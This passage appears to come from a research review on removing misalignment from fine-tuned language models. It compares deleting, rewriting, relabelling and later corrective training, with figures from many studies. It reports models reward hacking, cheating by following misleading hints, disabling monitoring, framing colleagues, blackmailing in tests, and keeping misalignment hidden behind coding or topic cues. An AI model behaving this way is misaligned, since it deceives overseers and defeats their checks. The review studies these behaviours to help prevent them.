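The explanations lead to different advice:

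| Why the behaviour survives | What should remove it |
|---|---|
| Milder versions remain | A stricter filter, or corrected answers |
| The teacher's text carries a hidden signal | Answers from a different teacher |
| The model infers a character from all the answers | Replacing enough answers to suggest a different character |
| The prompts leave the case open | More prompts of that kind, with good answers |
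| Pretraining fixed the behaviour | Changes to pretraining, since no fine-tuning data would be enough |

Corrected answers could help in every case but the last, so their success doesn't reveal the cause. A stricter filter is more informative. If the behaviour weakens steadily as the filter removes milder examples, those examples were probably responsible. In the replication with Gemma's negative answers, the behaviour barely weakened as the filter became stricter.

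If the cause is a hidden signal, the developer has to change which model writes the answers, even the harmless ones. Tang and Yen tried this by mixing answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers to the same questions from the original Qwen3-32B. With half the answers from each, a Qwen2.5 student avoided harm about as often as one trained only on the original model's answers. A Granite student reached the equivalent level only when three-quarters of its answers came from the original model.

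Changing teachers is expensive if the teacher is the best model available. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose editing the student's weights instead. They fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, covering different tasks. Each task changes the weights in its own way, but the trait should change them in much the same way every time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

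S⁻¹Δ̄.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the directions that vary most from task to task. The developer can exaggerate the remaining direction to see what the trait is, then remove that direction. In tests on Qwen2.5, this suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of task performance. The method returns a direction even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so a person still has to check what the direction does. It was also designed for a teacher and student with the same starting weights, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not have.

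If the prompts don't cover a situation, the developer needs to add examples that do, as the 660 questions about China showed. When Google DeepMind's team trained Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo on the same Olmo data, Gemini still showed clearly more negative emotion than Olmo did. The difference may come partly from pretraining, or it may arise because few of the Olmo prompts involve a user who keeps rejecting the model's answers. Adding such conversations, with calm replies, would test whether fine-tuning can close the gap.

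## Is it better to correct the harmful examples than to delete them?

Google DeepMind's team found that changing the answers to a few hundred prompts could remove a trait from Gemini, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Epifano made a similar comparison on emergent misalignment, with repeated training runs and several controls. Correcting a quarter of the harmful examples reduced the misalignment more than deleting the same quarter. But Epifano never deleted more than half of the harmful examples, so the experiments don't show what happens when a developer finds and deletes them all.

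### Deleting and rewriting the same examples

The training data combined 6,849 bad medical answers with the same number of ordinary chats. Epifano shuffled the bad answers once and took the first 10, 25 and 50 per cent of them. At each size, one version of the data left these examples out, and another kept the questions but replaced the answers. The rest of the data and the number of training steps stayed the same.

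Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote the new answers. It received each question and its bad answer, and had to write an accurate answer of similar length, format and tone that gave real advice instead of just telling the user to see a doctor. A judge model rated the answers for bad advice, and the average fell from 81 out of 100 for the original answers to less than 2 for the new ones.

| Bad examples changed | EM rate after deletion | EM rate after rewriting |
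|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 685 (10%) | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 1,712 (25%) | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 3,425 (50%) | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deletion had little effect at any size. Rewriting lowered the EM rate by about half a percentage point for every hundred examples at the two smaller sizes, and by slightly less at the largest.

Each figure is the average of three training runs with different random seeds. To compare two versions of the data, Epifano took the difference between them for each seed. If the three differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

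d ± 4.30 s/√3.

With many runs the multiplier would be about 1.96, but three runs give only a rough idea of how much the results vary. At 25 per cent, rewriting beat deletion by 7.3 points (interval 1.5 to 13.2). At 50 per cent the interval was narrower, from 10.0 to 14.5 points. The difference at 10 per cent could be due to chance. The effect of deleting a quarter of the bad examples could be anything from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0.

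Rewriting also improved the model's medical advice. On 200 medical questions kept out of training, rewriting a quarter of the bad answers in the training data raised the model's score by 17.3 points out of 100, compared with training on the unchanged data. Deleting the same quarter raised it by 4.5 points. When half the bad answers were rewritten or deleted, rewriting scored 26.1 points higher than deletion. But none of the models came close to the original. Another judge gave the original model 93 points and the model trained with a quarter of the bad answers rewritten about 54.

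### Other models and behaviours

Epifano repeated the 25 per cent comparison with another model, Gemma 4 12B, and with risky financial advice instead of medical advice. Rewriting beat deletion by 5.1 points on Gemma and by 14.9 points on the financial data, though the interval for the financial result runs from 3.4 to 26.4.

Across the original experiment and these two, rewriting gave the lower EM rate in all nine pairs of runs. If the two methods worked equally well, the chance of this result would be 1 in 512 (0.5⁹). However, runs in the same experiment used the same rewritten examples, so the pairs are not nine separate tests.

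Another experiment tested reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. Epifano trained Qwen on 605 examples of reward hacking and 605 harmless ones, using a much larger adapter because the rank-1 adapter barely produced the behaviour. On new tasks of the same kinds, the trained model hacked in 71 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples left the rate at 71 per cent, while replacing that quarter with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered it to 39 per cent.

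Honest attempts at other tasks worked just as well, with a rate of 36 per cent. Epifano decided in advance to count replacement as a success only if it undid at least half of the increase in the average hacking score. All three runs improved, but replacement missed that threshold by a third of a point on a 100-point scale, so the official result is unresolved. The model never became broadly misaligned, so the experiment measures the effect on the trained habit, not on emergent misalignment.

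### Why rewriting helped

Rewriting the harmful examples removes bad advice, adds newly worded text and correct medical information, and reduces the share of bad examples in the data. Epifano used other versions of the data to separate these effects.

The first control tested whether rewording alone would help. A model paraphrased 685 bad answers without correcting them. The EM rate was 29.6 per cent with the paraphrases and 28.5 per cent with the unchanged data, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the earlier gradient argument. Some paraphrases were worse than the originals. In one, "often considered harmless" became "completely safe".

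Another control replaced the same 685 bad answers with the good answers that came with the dataset, which GPT-4o had written. The EM rate was 25.1 per cent, close to the 24.8 per cent for Gemini's corrections. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on Gemini's writing style, though a difference of a few points could go unnoticed with three runs.

The remaining controls changed or added 1,712 examples:

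| The 1,712 bad examples | Examples added | EM rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | None | 28.5% |
| Kept | Careful model-written answers to unrelated questions | 22.7% |
| Deleted | None | 26.8% |
| Deleted | People's answers to unrelated questions | 26.3% |
| Deleted | A model's answers to the same unrelated questions | 21.8% |
| Deleted | Correct answers to new medical questions | 23.1% |
| Deleted | Corrected answers to the original questions | 19.5% |

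Training on correct answers to new medical questions had part of the effect of rewriting the harmful examples. Epifano ran this control with three more seeds, and over all six it averaged 3.8 points better than deletion and 5.1 points worse than rewriting. Correcting the answers to the original questions therefore seems to have an extra benefit, but the gap between rewriting and the control was statistically clear in only one of the two sets of three runs. Rewriting also led to better medical advice, by 6.6 points.

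The unrelated questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and were about home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. Adding these questions and people's answers to the training data barely changed the EM rate, even though bad examples then made up 37.5 per cent of the data, the same share as after rewriting. Dilution alone therefore doesn't explain why rewriting worked.

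A model's answers to the same questions helped much more than people's forum answers did. Telling the model that wrote the answers to respond as a careful, honest assistant who avoids harm lowered the EM rate by less than one further point, which Epifano counts as no meaningful difference. The experiments don't show why the model's answers worked better. The forum answers may have been too unlike an assistant's replies to affect how the trained model behaves as an assistant. The model-written answers may also have passed on some of their writer's attitude to harm, as correct science answers did in Tang and Yen's study.

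When Epifano added the careful answers and deleted nothing, the EM rate was 22.7 per cent. Deleting the bad quarter as well brought it to about 21 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the added answers. But they did not clearly improve the model's medical advice, so a developer who wants a good medical assistant still needs correct medical examples.

The choice of examples to rewrite mattered somewhat. Rewriting the 1,712 answers that a judge model rated most harmful lowered the EM rate by 3.5 points more than rewriting a random 1,712. The extra benefit was 2.2 points on Gemma, and there was none on the financial data.

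### What the comparison leaves open

Even after the largest deletion, the remaining 3,424 bad examples made up a third of the data and may have been enough to produce nearly the full effect. In Rosser and colleagues' test on risky financial advice, deleting every bad example removed the misalignment completely. If the medical data works the same way, the EM rate must fall sharply somewhere between deleting half the bad examples and deleting all of them. Epifano did not test either deleting or rewriting all of them.

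Keeping the number of training steps equal also affected the comparison. Deleting half of the bad examples cut the number of times the model trained on a bad example by only a third, while rewriting the same examples cut it by half. Training for fewer steps after deletion would have removed this difference, but then a lower EM rate might have come from less training.

A further objection is that the experiments show the value of adding good examples more than the value of correcting bad ones. Epifano accepts much of this. Adding careful answers about bicycles and pets, without deleting anything, reduced the unwanted behaviour about 64 per cent as much as rewriting a quarter of the medical answers did. This is partly good news for developers, because good examples can help even if the search for bad ones misses many of them.

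This study alone can't settle the question. It has one author, an independent researcher, and its main results come from three runs of a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. The tests with Gemma and the financial data used the same kind of adapter. Epifano also didn't check whether the models still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad medical data, and the standard questions can miss that misbehaviour.

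### Switching the labels in preference data

Preference data is easy to correct because each example contains a pair of answers. If the developer thinks the wrong answer was marked as better, they can switch the two labels. Xiao and Aranguri compared switching labels with deleting examples on OLMo 2 7B, using the 378,341 pairs from its preference training.

The method used to train OLMo 2, direct preference optimisation (DPO), gives a simple reason to expect more from switching. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, let

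m = β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))],

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(m), so training raises m with a strength of 1 − σ(m). At the start m is 0 and the strength is ½. Deleting the pair removes this push, and switching its labels replaces it with an equal push the other way. At first, then, switching should have twice the effect of deletion.

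The unwanted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests that include a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. After preference training, the model gave harmful answers 7.6 per cent of the time on 120 such requests, up from almost never. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by several methods, deleted or switched the highest-ranked ones, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each treatment.

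| Method of ranking | 3,000 deleted | 3,000 switched | 12,000 deleted | 12,000 switched | 30,000 deleted | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Judge model | 3.5 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Random | 6.8 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Both treatments worked best with 30,000 pairs chosen by activations, where deletion reduced the behaviour by about 63 per cent and switching by 78 per cent. But these results don't show that switching is better in general. At 3,000 pairs, deletion did better with all three targeted rankings. At 12,000, deletion did much better with the activation ranking, and switching did slightly better with the gradient ranking. With the judge model's ranking, switching never did better than deletion.

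Xiao and Aranguri suggest that switching needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the rest. That could explain a weak effect at small sizes, but not why switching would do worse than deletion. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the reported margins of error cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs.

Switching random pairs also reduced the behaviour, perhaps because thousands of wrong labels weaken everything the model learns from preference training, including the compliance. This may explain part of the success of switching pairs chosen by activations. The results on school mathematics problems fit this explanation. Preference training had raised the model's accuracy from 53.8 to 72.5 per cent. Accuracy was about 68 per cent after switching 30,000 pairs, whether chosen by activations or at random, but stayed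 near 73 per cent after deleting the ones chosen by activations.

Switching the two answers corrects a pair only if the rejected answer was better. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs that Goodfire describes, the request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred answer was a mocking poem and the rejected one was a refusal, and people could reasonably disagree about which is better. A selection of 30,000 pairs probably includes many in which the original label was right. Epifano, by contrast, had a model write each new answer to be correct, and the medical advice improved.

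A larger deletion worked better than switching. Twenty language models had written the answers in the preference data, and Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair containing an answer from any of the four models most over-represented among the suspicious pairs. With the best method of choosing these four, the rate of harmful answers fell to 1.2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics. But this deletion was far less selective. The four models had written the preferred answer in about 92,600 pairs, so it removed at least 24 per cent of the data.

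### Rephrasing harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared filtering with rewriting at a much earlier stage, pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. One model trained on all the text and another only on text that scored 0. For a third, they added versions of the pages scoring 1 to 3 that a language model had rewritten to explain the subject and its dangers. One page, about postcards of a lynching in Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child, much like Wu's analogy about teaching children about racism.

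All the models then had the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. This last step matters because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Maini and colleagues then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
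| With rephrased pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe on this test, while adding the rephrased pages made it safer than the model trained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But they give one figure per dataset, with no margin of error, so the rise from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent may not be reliable. The safest pages probably also differ from the rest in subject and style.

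The refusals and moral education were made from the most harmful pages (those scoring 4 or 5). They brought a further drop of 13.6 points, more than the rephrased pages did. Both show the model how to respond to harmful requests, as well as giving it safer text about the subject. Like Epifano's results, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from what the developer adds. However, the test measures only whether refusals survive later fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about other unwanted behaviours.

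### How many of the answers have to be correct?

A developer who can't correct every harmful example may want to know how much correction is enough. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. The share of correct answers ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across the sets. The sets were all the same size, so raising this share amounts to replacing wrong answers with correct ones. They did not compare correction with deletion.

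They then asked the models questions unrelated to the training subject and had a judge rate the answers from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). This table shows how many scored 4 or 5:

| Correct training answers | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

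Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones when nearly all the training answers were wrong, but a small number of correct answers greatly reduced the harm. Advice on the training subject needed a larger share of correct answers to recover. For models trained on the set with obvious legal errors, the judge rated 37 of 100 legal answers as dangerous or harmful when 25 per cent of the training answers were correct, and six when half were. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half of the data must be correct for a model to perform well.

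The paper is inconsistent about what happens above that level. The abstract claims that 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data "dramatically" damages performance on the training subject, but the results section calls the effect insignificant. The tables show few or no dangerous answers at those levels, but a large fall in the best ratings. With 10 per cent obvious errors in the finance data, 16 of 100 answers were rated excellent, compared with 89 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. No model was fine-tuned on entirely correct data, so the fine-tuning itself, rather than the errors, may have caused this fall.

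There are other reasons for caution. The misalignment table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, which looks like a copying error. Models trained on code gave no evil answers even when 90 per cent of the code was wrong, although training on bad code first revealed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, so the test may miss some misalignment.

The threshold of one half also didn't hold in Epifano's experiment, where the EM rate was still 14.1 per cent after half the medical answers were corrected. The models, training methods and tests all differed, so a developer has to find out how much correction is enough in each case.

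### Ignoring some of the words

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, tried a method between keeping a bad example and deleting it. The model still reads the whole answer during training, but the loss leaves out some of the tokens, so the model gets no push to produce them. If wₜ is 0 for those tokens and 1 for the others, the loss is

−Σ wₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / Σ wₜ.

To choose the tokens, they measured how much each token's log-probability rose when they added an existing adapter, trained on bad medical advice, to the original model. They then trained new, smaller models on the same 6,849 bad medical answers that Epifano used, but without the harmless chats. They ignored the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest scores when training one version, and a random 40 per cent when training another.

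| Tokens ignored | EM rate, Llama 1B | EM rate, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In Llama, medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens, while words such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "just" were common. Masud and Parvez suggest that the misalignment may come less from the false medical claims than from how confidently the answers state them. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples of bad advice tended to be overconfident. In Qwen, however, the token pattern mostly disappeared after adjusting for the tendency of rarer words to score higher.

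EM may have dropped so much simply because the treatment removed much of the training signal. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that training on bad advice changes most, so ignoring them removes much more of that signal than ignoring random tokens. The treated models also scored close to the original models on alignment and coherence, as they would if they had learned little from the data. A fairer control would ignore random tokens with the same total loss, but Masud and Parvez leave that test for later work. They trained each version only once and did not test whether the treated models gave good medical advice.

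This method also acted on all the bad answers, while Epifano left at least half of them untouched, so its success isn't evidence that ignoring tokens works better than deleting or rewriting the same examples. Unlike rewriting an answer, ignoring some of its words gives the model nothing better to learn.

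## Does corrective training after the fact remove the behaviour or hide it?

Deleting, rewriting or ignoring parts of the training data only helps a developer who is willing to repeat the training. Corrective training starts from the finished model, and on the usual tests it works very quickly. It is harder to tell whether the behaviour is gone or the tests no longer trigger it.

### How little training it takes

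Epifano took the three models trained on the unchanged mixture of bad medical advice and chat, and trained each one for another 107 steps, an eighth as many as in the original training. This was a single pass over 1,712 new examples of one of three kinds:

| Further training | EM rate | Quality of medical advice (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
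| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to questions from the bad data | 2.4% | about 75 |
| Original model, for comparison | 0.6% | 85.5 |

The same 1,712 corrected answers had lowered the EM rate only to 19.5 per cent when they replaced bad answers before training. It makes sense that later correction has a larger immediate effect, because it trains on good examples alone. Correct answers to other medical questions worked just as well, so a developer doesn't have to find the bad examples to get this effect.

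Training on chat alone halved the EM rate. It may not have done more because the misaligned model already predicted ordinary chat well and had little to learn from it. The training loss started at about 0.6 on the chat examples, compared with about 1.5 on both medical sets, where the model's predictions were much worse. Epifano inferred this explanation from the losses but did not test it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier repaired a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on insecure code. By Epifano's account, it took no more than 35 steps of training on secure code, or on correct health advice. Wang and colleagues also looked inside the model, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the model's activations h as

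h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where b and the directions dᵢ are fixed, and only a few of the strengths aᵢ are above zero for any given text. Each direction is called a latent. The researchers looked for latents that made the original model misaligned when they artificially raised their strength, and number 10 had the largest effect. The pretraining documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), it responded most to those that try to change the model's idea of who the assistant is. Wang and colleagues therefore called it the "toxic persona" latent.

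If training on insecure code mainly strengthens a character the model already learned in pretraining, a little good training could weaken that character without erasing it. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that retraining a model on health advice after it was trained on insecure code mainly suppresses the misalignment.

### Repair with unrelated data

The repair data doesn't have to contain advice. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it to express unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then trained it on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions, or a recognition task in which the model saw two summaries of a news article and had to pick the one it had written.

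They measured misalignment with the eight standard questions, a truthfulness test, and two scenarios in which the model could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. All four kinds of data lowered the average score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The original model scored 0.03. The kind of data mattered more in two open models, where correct advice generally worked best. On Qwen, the recognition task worked least well.

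Tagade and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is a breakdown of the model's normal character rather than the adoption of a coherent evil one. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different accounts of themselves. On this view, many kinds of ordinary work could help restore the normal character. But the order matters, because Qwen ended up more misaligned when it received correct financial or medical advice before the risky financial advice than when it received only the risky advice.

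### Does the length of the answers explain it?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that we can conclude much from a fast repair. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model became aligned within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the training with safe answers about as long as the risky ones, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

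Rao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that rapid repair largely disappears once they control for length, but their experiments support a narrower claim. They still describe the model as realigning on the length-matched data, and only its resistance to another round of bad advice clearly disappeared.

Length is an unlikely explanation for Epifano's result. The corrected answers had to stay within 25 per cent of the length of the bad ones, and Epifano chose chat examples that matched the corrected answers in length. The chat answers contained slightly more text, 130,000 tokens against 116,000, but training on them left an EM rate 12.5 points higher than training on the corrected answers did (interval 5.8 to 19.2). However, Epifano did not train the repaired models on bad advice again, and that was the test in which length made the difference for Rao and colleagues.

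### How to tell removal from suppression

Correction removes a behaviour if, whatever the prompt, the corrected model is no more likely to show it than a model that never learned it, and is no quicker to learn it if trained to. If the model can still produce the behaviour but the usual prompts no longer bring it out, the correction has only suppressed it. This happened in the model with two weights described earlier, where one of the weights still produced bad answers.

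A developer can look for suppressed behaviour by writing test prompts that resemble the bad training data, or by training the corrected model further. If ordinary training on an unrelated subject brings the behaviour back, the correction only suppressed it. Training on the original bad examples is a harsher test, but it needs a comparison with the original model, because a model that was never misaligned will also learn the behaviour from enough bad examples.

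Internal measurements might give a more direct answer. A developer could check, for instance, whether the toxic persona latent is as quiet in the corrected model as in the original, on a wide range of prompts. So far such measurements have not been very dependable. Rao and colleagues tracked the adapter's weights v during training and computed the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t),

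where t is the training step. The cosine is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they turn back. An earlier study had found a sharp turn at the point where misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues found turns too, but these did not coincide with changes in the model's behaviour.

The change that bad medical training made to the model was almost at right angles to Epifano's "reckless advisor" direction, so a corrected model could look normal on one internal measure and still have the behaviour.

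*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and reports that a low overall misalignment rate can hide large changes in some of them. It also warns that researchers can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour.

### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested corrected models on familiar-looking prompts in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, much like a coding task. They also tried dilution, in which the model trained on the insecure code and the chat together:

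| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mixture with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, mixture with 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 20% insecure code | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 90% insecure code | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 chat examples | almost none | 0.41% |

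Later correction worked far better than dilution here. With the coding prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were still misaligned, ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. But each of the three training runs produced 800 answers, so if the figure covers all of them, about ten answers out of 2,400 were misaligned. That is evidence of a small amount of remaining misalignment rather than a large hidden problem. The repairs that took 35 or 107 steps used much less data and might leave more misalignment.

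Dubiński and colleagues explain the hidden misalignment by noting that a model can lower its loss on bad examples in two ways. It can change its behaviour in general, or only when a prompt resembles those examples. Training on harmless chat counteracts the general change but has little effect on how the model responds to prompts that look like code. When insecure code is mixed with harmless data, it also keeps reinforcing the narrower behaviour until training ends, which is probably why dilution left so much more of it than later correction did.

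The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and the 20 per cent that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user said "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

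Most real training sets contain far more good examples than bad ones, so a model trained on them may well pass the standard questions whether or not it has learned something harmful. Deleting or rewriting only part of the bad data also leaves a diluted mixture, so a fall in the EM rate afterwards needs the same check. The developer can only write the right test prompts by knowing what the bad examples looked like, so it is worth keeping a copy of any that are deleted.

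### Correcting answers that have already gone wrong

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, compared several kinds of later correction on two deliberately misaligned models. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt. For example, if the prompt claimed that a senior researcher had given the answer as (E), the model picked (E) even though it was wrong. Without a hint, it answered normally. The other model had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and gave misaligned answers to 29.5 per cent of open questions without any particular cue.

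To correct the cheating model, He and colleagues used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model had no specific cue for the data to target, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on this data with gradient ascent on the bad examples and with two kinds of reinforcement learning.

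The standard kind was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. If these have mean μ and standard deviation σ, an answer with score r gets the advantage

A = (r − μ)/σ.

Training makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This becomes a problem as the correction takes effect, because the model seldom starts a bad answer and so gets little practice at recovering from one. Earlier research also found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that gets past those tokens can behave as badly as before.

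He and colleagues' own method, prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL), gives the model this practice:

1. Collect bad answers from the misaligned model.
2. Have the model being corrected answer each prompt from the beginning, as in GRPO.
3. Also give it the opening of a bad answer, cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens, and have it write the rest.
4. Score only the part that it wrote, and compare it only with other continuations of the same opening.

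The model might, for example, receive an unfinished answer that has just mentioned the hint pointing to (E). It gets a reward of +1 if it still reaches the right answer and −1 if it picks (E). For the insecure-code model, the reward was a judge model's alignment score. He and colleagues sometimes ran a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a warm-up.

They also tested SFT with bad openings, which taught the model a fixed recovery from each one. The next table gives the results for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B. Of the questions the model answered correctly without a hint, the exploit rate is the share on which it switched to a wrong option when a hint pointed there.

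| Method | Accuracy without hints | Exploit rate | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 more cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 26.1% | – | – |
| Cheating model | 45.5% | 70.3% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 44.7% | – | – |
| SFT | 57.2% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| SFT with bad openings | 56.8% | 8.4% | – | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
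| PEARL | 58.7% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Every method except gradient ascent made the model harder to mislead than the original. Ordinary reasoning examples unrelated to hints roughly doubled the exploit rate after SFT, GRPO and PEARL, but PEARL's rate was the lowest both before and after this increase.

PEARL's advantage was less consistent on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. PEARL's exploit rate after correction was 1.6 per cent, against 3.9 per cent for SFT, but SFT held up better against 2,000 more cheating examples. GRPO without a warm-up failed, with an exploit rate of 74.8 per cent. Gradient ascent had the lowest rate, 0.6 per cent, because it had ruined the model, which answered fewer than 1 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt contained a hint.

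On the insecure-code version of GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues also tried the remedies that Wang and Tagade had studied. This table shows the share of misaligned answers after correction, and again after the corrected models had trained on more insecure code:

| Method | After correction | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
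| Recognising its own text | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |
| Secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| SFT on safety answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT with bad openings | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO, with warm-up | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL, with warm-up | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

He and colleagues call the SFT correction fragile because misalignment climbed back to 14.8 per cent. But the original model, which had no misalignment to hide, reached 26.5 per cent when trained on the same data, so the behaviour's return is not evidence that SFT had merely hidden it. All the corrected models in the table ended up at or below the original model's rate, and those trained with reinforcement learning were much harder to misalign. Filtering pretraining data is another way to make a model resist this kind of later training.

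Training on the recognition task cut the share of answers bad enough to count as misaligned from 29.5 to 5.2 per cent, but it did not make the answers better on average. The average alignment score was 66 out of 100 for the misaligned model and 63 after the training, compared with 83 for the original model.

Only part of PEARL's advantage comes from the bad openings. Both kinds of reinforcement learning worked better on this model without the warm-up, with GRPO leaving 0.25 per cent of answers misaligned and PEARL 0.13 per cent. PEARL also had the model write up to three times as many answers per prompt. When He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of answers, its misalignment rate after 18,000 insecure examples was 1.5 per cent, against 0.12 per cent for PEARL. Reinforcement learning seems to account for most of the improvement over SFT, and the bad openings make that improvement last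 longer.

PEARL did little damage to the model's general ability. After correction, the insecure-code model answered 53.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 55.2 per cent for the original. Further training on reasoning examples did not bring the misalignment back after any of the methods tested, and after SFT it lowered the misalignment rate from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent.

The same judge model supplied the reward and measured the result, which could have favoured PEARL, but three other judges also found very little misalignment after PEARL. A more important gap is that the misalignment tests used open questions rather than coding prompts like those Dubiński and colleagues used, so PEARL may have removed the misalignment that appears in ordinary conversation and left some that appears only with code. PEARL also needs a judge that can recognise the bad behaviour, which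 is harder when the behaviour is subtle.

### When the corrective examples overfit

Corrective training can overfit, much as a cleaning rule can. The model learns to behave well on prompts like those in the training set but behaves as before on others. Dubiński and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become misaligned. After training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

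The cheating model studied by He and colleagues may also make correction look easier than it is. The hints in the tests came from the same four families as those in the corrective data, such as claims by an expert or lines of grading code. A stricter test would leave one family out of the corrective data and check whether the model still followed hints from that family.

The content of the training examples matters as well as the range of prompts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models' blackmail in tests came from internet text. It found that demonstrations of good conduct did little to stop the blackmail, and that teaching the model the reasons for good conduct did more. A model that has learned a reason may be able to apply it to situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

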